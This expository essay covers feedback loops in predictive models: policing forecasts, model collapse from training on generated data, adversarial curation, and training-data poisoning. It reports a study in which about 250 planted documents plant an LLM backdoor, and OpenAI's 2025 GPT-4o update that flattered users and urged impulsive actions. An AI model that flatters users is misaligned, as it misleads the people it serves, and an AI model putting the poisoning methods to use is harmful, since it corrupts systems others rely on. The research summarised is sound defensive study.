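Steady poisoning does not affect this calculation, because it cancels out of the differences. For k = 0.8, the errors of 1, 1.8 and 2.44 in the table give 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, the correct value. But a single poisoned batch can make the result badly wrong. If the model starts at its stable point and an attacker corrupts only the next round, the errors are 0, 1 and 0.8, and the formula gives −0.2 instead of 0.8. An engineer would conclude that people mildly correct the model's errors when they actually reinforce them strongly. Changes in the outside world can distort the result in the same way, as Hardt acknowledges for environments that drift over time.

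The calculation also works only if people respond to the model that the engineers are tracking. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study institutions that disclose one model and use another, such as an airline that advertises one price on comparison sites and charges a different one on its own site. Customers respond to the disclosed model. If that model stays fixed while the airline retrains the hidden one, the hidden model's measured loop gain is zero, however strongly customers react to the advertised price.

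## Predictive policing: when predictions decide where data are collected

The theory of performative prediction describes people who change their behaviour in response to a model. But a model can distort its own data even if nobody's behaviour changes, if its predictions decide where data are collected. Police forecasting software is the best-studied example. It predicts where crime will occur, officers patrol those places, and the crimes they find become data for the next forecast. Crimes elsewhere may never enter the data, much as a false report of a road closure may keep away drivers whose phones would show that the road is open.

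### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, checked police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, against an estimate of drug use that did not depend on the police. They estimated the number of drug users in each square of a city grid by combining a national health survey, in which people report their own drug use, with a computer-generated population that matched Oakland's demographics.

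Estimated drug use varied mainly with population density, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white and low-income areas as in the rest of the city. Part of this gap could reflect street dealing, which may not happen where drug users live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends the study on the grounds that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use takes place indoors.

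Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, on the records for every day of 2011. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes that trigger aftershocks. For each square, it predicts

crime rate at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes. Each of these crimes is expected to trigger θ more, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. One objection to the analogy, relayed in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), is that seismographs are everywhere and so detect an earthquake wherever it happens, while police officers are not everywhere.

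The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups. This first run contained no feedback, so the algorithm was only reproducing the skew in the records.

In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in every square they targeted, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and the others widened. The assumed 20% limits the feedback, because even a square that the algorithm flags every day ends up with a record only 20% larger than before. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the records are skewed, but it assumes the feedback rather than measuring it.

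### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B, so they could prove what happens in the long run. In their model, an urn contains one red ball for each recorded incident in A and one black ball for each in B. Each day, the officer goes to the district matching the colour of a ball drawn at random. That ball goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

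Suppose that the districts have equal crime, that each starts with one record, and that the officer finds an incident on every visit. The first days might look like this:

| Day | Records for A | Records for B | Chance of a patrol in A | District drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | B |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 60% | A |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% | A |

By the sixth day, A has a 71% chance of a patrol through luck alone, and nothing pulls this figure back towards 50%. On day 2, for example, A's share of the records is two thirds. The next draw has a two-thirds chance of raising it to three quarters and a one-third chance of lowering it to one half. On average the share stays at two thirds, which means the loop gain, in the terms used for traffic, is 1.

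Each new ball changes the shares less than the one before, so the shares eventually settle, but they can settle anywhere. The final share is drawn at random from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball each, all outcomes are equally likely, and there is an even chance that one of two identical districts will end up with more than three quarters of the patrols. With 100 balls each, the outcome usually stays within a few percentage points of 50%. A lower crime rate slows the process without changing the possible outcomes, so where the shares settle depends only on the early record and chance.

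If crime rates differ, all patrols in the urn model eventually go to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give an example with a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in B. But B would then supply 54.8% of the new records, which would attract still more patrols. The odds that a new record comes from B are always 1.1 times the odds of a patrol there, so the shares cannot settle until B has every patrol.

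This result concerns the very long run. If both districts start with 100 records and the officer makes one visit a day, B's share would take about 370 years to reach 60% on the average path. With 1,000 visits a day, it would take a little over four months, although a city with that many visits would probably start with far more records.

Forgetting old data speeds up the process. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% after every round. In their Oakland data, the district with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, the second had 379 and a randomly chosen district had 7. Survey-based estimates of daily drug use were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents. They paired the first district with each of the other two and simulated 1,000 days of patrols. In both cases, patrols converged on the first district alone.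 The random district had 39% of the estimated drug use in its pair but started with 1% of the records.

In the traffic model of Storch and colleagues, forgetting helped erase a false delay as long as somebody drove on the road. In the urn model, forgetting erases the evidence about the district without patrols, and no new evidence replaces it. Once a district loses its last ball, no officer visits it again, even if both districts have equal crime.

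### Crimes that residents report

Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby, which weakens the loop. Suppose A and B have equal crime, A gets 80% of the patrols, and reports count as much as officers' discoveries. Over ten days, the officer finds eight incidents in A and two in B, while residents report ten in each. A then has 18 of the 30 new records, or 60%. Its share of patrols was 30 points above an equal split, but its share of new records is only 10 points above, so the loop gain is one third and early errors fade.

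Reports also prevent the runaway result when the districts' crime rates differ. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to their examples and shows the long-run share of patrols sent to the district with more crime.

| Districts compared | Share in proportion to crime | Discoveries only | Discoveries and reports weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
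| Oakland's first and second districts | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's first and random districts | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports do not remove the error completely, though in the urn model an equal mix leaves an error of only one to five points. PredPol's actual algorithm seemed less stable in their simulations and remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

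These calculations assume that residents report the same proportion of crimes everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá, where the share of victims who said they had reported a crime ranged from 13% to 33% by district. They trained a PredPol-like model on reported crimes only. It predicted about a fifth of the true number of hotspots in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, and 26% too many in Kennedy, where 28% did. The simulation had no patrol feedback, so unequal reporting alone caused these errors. Reports keep patrols from drifting without limit, but patrols then follow the pattern of reporting, which may differ from the pattern of crime.

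### Discarding records to cancel the feedback

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the forecasting algorithm unchanged. When an officer finds an incident, the system draws a second ball and keeps the record only if that ball has the other district's colour. The system therefore discards a larger share of discoveries from districts that police visit more often.

Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 visits, B gets 100, and each visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime. Officers find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The system keeps 10% of A's incidents and 90% of B's, which leaves nine from each. The records it keeps reflect the equal crime rates, so the loop gain is zero, but it discards 82 of the 100 records. Survey statisticians get the same balance by weighting each record in inverse proportion to the chance of collecting it.

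If the data include reports from residents, the system applies this filter only to incidents that officers discovered. In simulations of PredPol's algorithm with the filter, predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct shares. Using the filter requires knowing how likely a patrol was in each district, which is difficult if officers choose their own routes. The filter also cannot supply data about a place that nobody visits. Ensign and colleagues warn that the method may fail if discoveries and reports do not track true crime rates.

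A document from the National Academies recommends the simpler rule of using no data on crimes that police discover themselves. This breaks the feedback loop, but the forecasts then depend on what residents report.

### Evidence from real patrols

PredPol mainly replies to its critics that it already follows a similar rule. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the company says it uses neither drug offences nor arrests to make predictions. The law professor Andrew Ferguson called the Oakland study hypothetical for a related reason. In *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, published in The Appeal, Lum and Isaac answer that records of any crime depend partly on where police look, and that they chose drugs because health surveys offer an independent comparison. They add that Oakland had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol before cancelling the plan.

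The only randomised test of racial bias among these studies comes from people close to the company. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas from either the algorithm or a human analyst, with the source assigned at random. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but the racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly. Arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower in the algorithm's areas.

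Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The trial covered burglary and car crime, which victims usually report. The trial's design also makes a slow feedback loop hard to detect. The maps alternated from day to day, so any skew that built up in the records over months could affect both kinds of day and largely cancel out of the comparison. The trial is therefore better evidence about the immediate effect on arrests than about the feedback loop.

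Two other field results suggest that the loop may often be weak. In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues describe, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hotspot patrols. Patrols that produce so few records add little to the system's data. Patrols may also deter crime. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) cites a study of Dallas patrol cars in which 10% less police presence led to 7% more crime. If 10% more presence likewise cuts crime by 7%, officers record only about 2% more incidents (1.10 × 0.93 ≈ 1.02) rather than 10% more, which reduces the urn's loop gain from 1 to roughly a quarter. But deterrence varies, and a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that targeted patrols reduced crime.

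The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that, in practice, PredPol predicted more crime in areas with fewer white residents. The deputy police chief of Elgin, whose department had stopped using the software, called this "policing bias-by-proxy". However, a comparison between areas cannot show whether feedback had increased the disparity or the software had only inherited it.

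Recent research still relies on simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of PredPol's algorithm under eight settings. Inequality in police numbers between neighbourhoods grew in all eight. Simple hotspot maps, the traditional alternative, also increased inequality in six settings when they used one month of data. PredPol was more accurate and usually fairer on average, but its bias usually grew faster.

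PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. Unlike in the urn model, the bias sometimes stopped growing or shrank because the pattern of real crime changed. The simulation also differs from the urn model in that each extra officer in a neighbourhood detects fewer additional crimes. One officer detects half of the neighbourhood's crimes, two detect 75% and three detect 87.5%, which limits how much new data concentrated patrols can produce. Semsar and colleagues left out deterrence, which would weaken the loop further.

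### A few false records at the start

None of these studies tests the loop with planted false records, so the effect of a deliberate attack has to be inferred from the urn model. Suppose two districts, A and B, have equal crime and ten genuine records each, and new records come only from crimes that officers discover. If an attacker adds two false records for A, its average long-run share of patrols rises from 50% to 12/22, or 54.5%.

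If a coin toss decided each patrol instead, the false records would soon stop mattering, and A would have about 50.1% of the records after 1,000 new discoveries. The loop makes this temporary error permanent, which counts as amplification even though the error does not grow on average. The error's effect would also be nearly impossible to detect from A's final share, because luck alone gives that share a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points under the loop.

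If the attacker waits until each district has 500 genuine records, the same two false records raise A's average share by only 0.1 points. When crime rates are unequal and there is no forgetting, the starting record does not affect the final result, but it can affect patrols for as long as anyone is likely to use the system.

Reports from residents and the correction of Ensign and colleagues both make an early falsification fade. Neither protects against an attacker who keeps phoning in false reports, because the correction does not change reports. If residents of each district report ten real incidents a day and the attacker adds one false report a day in district A, a system that uses only reports will send 52.4% of patrols there for as long as the calls continue.

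The closest experiment is a simulation by Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*. They divided an artificial city into 1,600 cells and placed 2% of the initial crimes in 32 of them, which gave those cells about twice the normal number. Later crimes occurred at random across the city, but PredPol's algorithm quickly reinforced the initial difference. Hotspots also formed when all the initial crimes were placed at random, so planted records may affect where hotspots appear more than whether they do. When police presence added few records, the cells did not split into heavily and lightly recorded groups.

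In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham added false crimes to a simulated set of 620, without a feedback loop. When the additions were below about 5%, their effect on the algorithm's estimates was hard to distinguish from natural variation. That is reassuring for a single forecast, but it also means that a small falsification could go unnoticed. Brantingham points out that places just below the cut-off for police attention are the most sensitive. If police visit the 20 highest-ranked places, a few false records could lift the 21st onto the list, and officers sent there might then find real crimes that keep it on the list.

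## Language and image models trained on model-made data

In predictive policing, forecasts influence which crimes enter the data. Generative models, which produce text or images, influence later models more directly because they produce part of the training data themselves. People post model-made text and pictures online, and developers collect some of this material when they gather web pages to train new models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a 2024 figure from OpenAI's chief executive that puts ChatGPT's output at about a thousandth of the words humanity produces each day. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that LAION-5B, a set of web images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, already contains model-made pictures.

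The usual worry about this loop is model collapse, a loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It can happen without an attacker, because every model makes some errors and the next one learns them. Attackers can also exploit the loop by influencing which outputs people keep or by planting documents in the training data.

### The original experiment

The best-known study is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a standard collection of text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block with another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this artificial text alone and used it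 to generate the dataset for the model after that.

The measure of average error was perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model predicts the next token about as well as a guess among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on real text had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it again, by what the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". As Schaeffer and colleagues read the published curve, perplexity rose at first, then fell, and after a few generations settled 12.5–50% above that of the first model.

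The text deteriorated badly. Given a passage about English church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more of the sentences that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases made matters worse and doubled the perplexity.

In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance declined only slightly. These models also went through their data ten times instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference between the two versions.

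The experiment had no control in which every generation was trained on the first model's output. The second model in the chain comes close to one because it was trained on the output of a model trained only on real text. Any further decline in later models is an effect of the feedback.

### Why rare words disappear first

Sampling alone can cause collapse, even if every model copies the word frequencies in its data perfectly. Suppose a word makes up one token in a million and each dataset has a million tokens. The chance that the word is missing from the next dataset is about 37%. If it is missing, the model trained on that dataset never produces it, so the word is missing from every later dataset too.

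On average, a word's frequency in one generation equals its frequency in the generation before. The loop gain is therefore 1, as it was for the police patrols in the urn model. The patrol shares settled because old records stayed in the urn. Here each dataset replaces the last, so the random steps do not shrink, and the frequencies keep changing at random until only one word is left. Shumailov and colleagues prove that this must happen eventually. Similarly, they prove that the spread of a bell curve shrinks to zero when the curve is repeatedly fitted to its own samples.

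Total collapse can take a very long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A name that occurred five times could vanish within a few generations, while a common word would survive for an enormous number. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that total collapse takes a number of generations proportional to the size of the dataset times the variety of its contents. At the scale of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing it. The early loss of rare facts, names and styles is therefore a more realistic concern than total collapse.

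### Replacing old data or keeping it

Training a model doesn't remove existing data from the web, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with synthetic data in each generation to adding synthetic data to the old data. They proved that the two approaches give different results for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an outcome.

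Each batch of data contains random noise, so a model fitted to it misses the true relationship slightly. Let V be the average squared error that one batch causes:

V = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of inputs and T the number of examples in the batch. If new data replace old, then

new estimate = previous estimate + error from the new batch

The errors are independent, so their squares add up on average. After n generations the squared error is nV, which grows without limit.

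If the data accumulate, the n-th model learns from n batches of equal size. A fit to the older n − 1 batches gives the previous estimate. A fit to the newest batch alone gives the previous estimate plus a new error. Averaging over all n batches leaves

new estimate = previous estimate + (error from the new batch)/n

Squaring turns 1/n into 1/n², so the total is V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²). The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

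Part of the benefit comes from having more data. To isolate this effect, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a case in which synthetic data replace all the earlier data but the dataset grows by one batch each time. The new error then has a variance of V/n, and the variances add up to V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows slowly but has no limit.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
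|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of V. In all three columns, each model's full error carries over to the next, so the loop gain is 1. Accumulation limits the damage only by reducing the effect of each new error.

The bound also depends on the errors being random. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not treat the case where an attacker shifts every synthetic batch by the same amount s. These shifts do not cancel, so they add directly rather than as squares. If data accumulate, the n-th model is off by s(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is about 4.2s after 100 generations and grows without limit. If the later batches instead came from the true source with the same shift, the error would stay below s. Keeping old data therefore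 slows the amplification of a constant shift but does not stop it. The earlier bound on a shifted stable point does not apply either, because it requires a loop gain below 1.

### Tests on stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on the original stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous training data, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it. When each replacement dataset was larger than the last, the models still got worse, though more slowly, as the formula predicts.

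Results for other kinds of model were less clear-cut. For a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, most of the rise in error under replacement came in the first synthetic generation, and the error then stayed roughly level for the rest of the eight generations. For a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. Glasses and accessories disappeared from the pictures, although the model still produced men and women. With replacement, all the faces ended up looking the same. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated.

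The error grew under replacement in almost every test and held steady under accumulation in most of them. As in the original experiment, the tests compared later models with the first model and did not include a parallel line of models trained only on the first model's output.

### How a small synthetic share can limit progress

A more pessimistic result followed later in 2024. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether a larger dataset still improves a model if a fixed share of it is synthetic. For linear regression with plenty of data, they find that the error on real data is approximately

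σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data depart from the true relationship. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows but the second does not, so beyond some point, more data of the same mixture bring almost no improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and say that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause it.

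How much this matters depends on the size of the dataset. If σ² = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 and the synthetic share is 1%, the second term is 0.0001. With 10,000 examples the first term is 0.01, so the synthetic data add only 1% to the error. With a million examples the two terms are equal, and with 100 million the synthetic data make the error about a hundred times larger than it would be with real data alone. "Collapse" in this sense means that the model improves less than it would with real data alone, though its error may still fall as the dataset grows.

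The formula compares a single round of training with a control model trained only on real data, so it has no feedback that could make errors grow or fade over generations. Dohmatob and colleagues also studied a loop in which each round mixes fresh real data with output from the previous model. In the long run, the error settles at the ordinary error divided by 1 − p², where p is the synthetic share of the data. This makes it a third higher than the ordinary error at a share of one half, and 5.3 times as high at 90%. As the share approaches 100%, the error grows with each generation, as it does under replacement. Even where the loop was stable, the mixture did worse than the real part of the data used alone.

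Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 language models on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Even moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expect a plateau at larger sizes, but the language models had not clearly reached one. In two-layer networks that recognise handwritten digits, the improvement did level off.

Both sides ran their language experiments on stories written by language models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and Mixtral wrote the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues treated as real. The experiments can still show what happens when a model learns from a copy of its data, but they reveal little about how the variety in human writing is lost, since the starting text had already lost some of it.

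### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. One group of researchers trained an image generator on faces it had generated, and a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same curve because the error had stopped rising. Their own limit of 1.64 can also be interpreted either way.

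The two theorems address different questions and do not contradict each other, but they still differ in substance on c, the gap between synthetic and real data. In the accumulation proof, the gap closes as the data grow, because a larger batch gives a better model, whose output is closer to the truth. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the gap fixed while the dataset grows. Their assumption is better if a model has a flaw that more data cannot fix, or if somebody introduces the flaw on purpose. Accumulation better describes how the web changes over time.

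Research in 2026 has moved towards identifying the conditions under which training on model-made data causes collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers retain and how the dataset grows, not on recursion alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that a small synthetic share can induce collapse, but also cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that the effect may be weaker in realistic training. The loop can even help, according to a theoretical model in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, which predicts that successive learners can settle on a well-structured dataset instead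 of degrading.

There is little dispute about the remedy. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard remedy as anchoring the training data with real human text.

### Evidence from the public web

All these results come from closed loops in which researchers decided what each generation of models would learn from. On the web, many companies' models contribute material, people keep writing, and developers filter what they collect. Meta trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion, and this growth fits accumulation better than replacement. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely but that some rare material will be lost. Their assessment is not neutral, because two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation study.

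There is little direct evidence that this loop has harmed a model. Synthetic images in a web dataset prove only that the loop exists. The essay *Dream machine* (2026) calls the published evidence on recent releases "mixed" and adds that companies have mostly not disclosed how far they filter out synthetic content. A controlled test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on web data with the synthetic part and one without. None of the works discussed here reports such a comparison, which would require reliable labels for model-made text. Newer models have also improved for many reasons, which could hide a modest loss.

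### When people choose which outputs survive

Most model-made pictures never reach a training set, because people discard the ones they dislike. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge their favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove that training on such selections makes later models produce more of what people select, even if no developer intended this.

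They use a standard model of choice, in which each picture x has a reward r(x) and users pick it from a set with probability

e^(r(x)) / (sum of e^r over all the pictures in the set)

Suppose a model produces pictures of types A and B in equal numbers, and users keep one picture from each set of four. If they are twice as likely to choose any given A as any given B, 63% of the pictures they keep are of type A. A model trained on these produces 63% A, and the next round of selection raises the share to 74%. After five rounds it is 94%, and after ten it is above 99%. The rise beyond 63% comes entirely from feedback, since the share would stay at 63% if users kept choosing from the first model's output.

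Ferbach and colleagues prove that without real data the average reward rises to its maximum and all differences in reward vanish. They tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of human users. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 pictures and the classifier chose 2,500 of them. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, they came to dominate the generated pictures. In another test, it favoured pictures it could classify with confidence, whatever they showed. The class sizes still became more and more unequal, because some classes are easier to recognise than others.

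When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward rose a little before settling. This shows that real data can stop the drift, although the comparison changed the data and left the feedback loop in place. The proved limit on how far the model can move requires a smaller synthetic share, below a quarter if users choose from four pictures.

Real users also change their tastes, partly in response to what models show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds this second feedback loop and finds a risk that preferences drift along with the model while variety disappears. When companies train directly on users' ratings, those preferences affect the model without first passing through published pictures.

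### Hostile choosers

If people's selections steer a model, a rival company could pay people to select badly. Wei and Zhang study this attack in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. Their main theorem shows that the model still moves towards what honest users want if the covariance between the rewards of honest and hostile users is positive, as it is when both groups tend to like the same pictures. The guarantee doesn't hold if the covariance is negative, although the attack may still fail.

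In the example with four pictures, the outcome depends heavily on the number of attackers. Suppose hostile users pick a B whenever they see one.

| Share of hostile users | Share of A after one round | Share of A in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 100% |
| 20% | 51% | about 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% |

When attackers make up 10% of users, they slow the rise of A but cannot prevent it, so the feedback eventually erases their influence. At 20%, they lower A's share by 11 percentage points in one round and by about 40 in the long run. In this example, the feedback loop damps an attack if fewer than one user in eight is hostile and amplifies it if more are. Above that threshold, whenever B becomes rare, it gains more from the attackers than it loses to honest users.

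Wei and Zhang tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who preferred some classes to others. The attacker learned these preferences from its own customers, then reversed the choice in the 20% of picture pairs where a reversal would do the most harm. The reward ran from 1 for the least popular class to 10 for the most popular, so equal numbers of every class would average 5.5. After one round, the average was 6.36 without the attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 with it, so one round of attack roughly cancelled the users' influence. Over further rounds the average kept falling, until the model produced mostly the least popular classes.

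In the control runs, honest selection raised the reward steadily. Reversing the same number of choices at random did less damage than the attack, and the results varied from run to run, so the careful choice of pairs accounts for much of the harm. Image quality hardly changed under the attack, so a check for blurred or garbled images would miss it.

Adding real photographs, the usual remedy for collapse, did not restore what users wanted. It pulled the model back towards the photographs' mixture of classes, which ignores users' preferences. Wei and Zhang also warn that filtering out unusual choices could remove the genuine tastes of minorities. The attacker in their study has advantages that a real one might lack, including customers with the same tastes as the rival's and a known rate of success. Twenty per cent of all comparisons would also be a lot for an attacker to control on a large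 platform.

### Whether poison reaches the next model

Hostile choosers have to act in every round. An attacker could do less work by poisoning one model's training data and letting that model pass the poison on to later models. Developers often train new models on text that an older model wrote for that purpose, so the poison has a way to spread.

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) finds that content planted by ordinary poisoning attacks rarely appears in the synthetic text a poisoned model generates, and that models trained on that text are unlikely to be affected. The main reason is that the attacker does not control the questions developers ask when they generate the data. For example, a planted lie about one obscure subject will not appear in the model's answers about cooking or algebra.

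In the terms used for traffic, the loop gain k is the poison's share of the synthetic text divided by its share of the original training data. If poison makes up 1% of the training data and 0.01% of the output, k is 0.01, and almost none is left after two generations unless somebody plants it again. The same study describes an attack designed to raise k by tying the poison to material that is likely to appear in ordinary answers. Poison planted by new methods may therefore not fade as it does with existing ones.

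These experiments trace poison from one model to the next in the laboratory, but they do not establish that it has spread this way between released models.

### A small number of planted documents

Poisoning training data may be easier than researchers had assumed. Earlier work measured an attacker's power as the percentage of the training data they controlled, which suggests that huge datasets are safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with poisoned documents mixed in. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

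The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, at about 250, regardless of model and dataset size. The largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so a far smaller share of poisoned data was enough for the largest models. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

This seems to conflict with the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, in which the damage depends on the share of bad data. The results probably differ because they measure different things. Average error covers all inputs, so good data dilute the bad. A trigger appears almost only in the poisoned documents, so adding more clean documents does not help, because they contain nothing to contradict the poisoned ones.

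Souly and colleagues trained each model once, without feedback between generations. They showed how little it takes to introduce an error, but did not test whether the error would grow afterwards. The trigger's rarity protects the backdoor from dilution during training, but it also keeps the backdoor out of synthetic text, because developers are unlikely to type the trigger by accident.

However, the poisoned documents can outlast the model. If they stay on the web and developers keep collecting old pages along with new ones, every later model may learn the backdoor directly from them. Keeping old data limits the random errors behind model collapse, but it would also keep the poisoned documents in the training data, and the growing amount of clean text around them would offer little protection.

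## The ChatGPT update shaped by users' ratings, April 2025

Chatbot companies can train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, as well as on model-generated text. If users reward flattery, the model may learn to flatter.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The user ratings that shaped the update were presumably honest, since no source suggests that anyone falsified them. But a rating records what pleased a user at that moment, which may differ from what was true or good for them.

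### From release to withdrawal

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

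The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Which answers score highest depends on both the signals and their relative weights.

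The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

According to a New York Times investigation, which Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the winning version was called HH internally. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected.

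The A/B test was badly suited to catching this error because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If users upvote flattery, a flattering model scores well in both training and the test. Staff who tried the model provided an independent measurement, much as wired road sensors provide a check on phone data, but OpenAI overruled it.

### How far OpenAI blames the ratings

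In its first account, OpenAI blames feedback fairly directly, saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second account is more cautious. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that each of the changes may have contributed, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so was "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

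OpenAI treats the ratings as a probable contributor. It gives no figure for their weight and reports no comparison with a model trained without them. "Amplifying" here means only that the ratings made the shift larger, which one round of training could do without a feedback loop.

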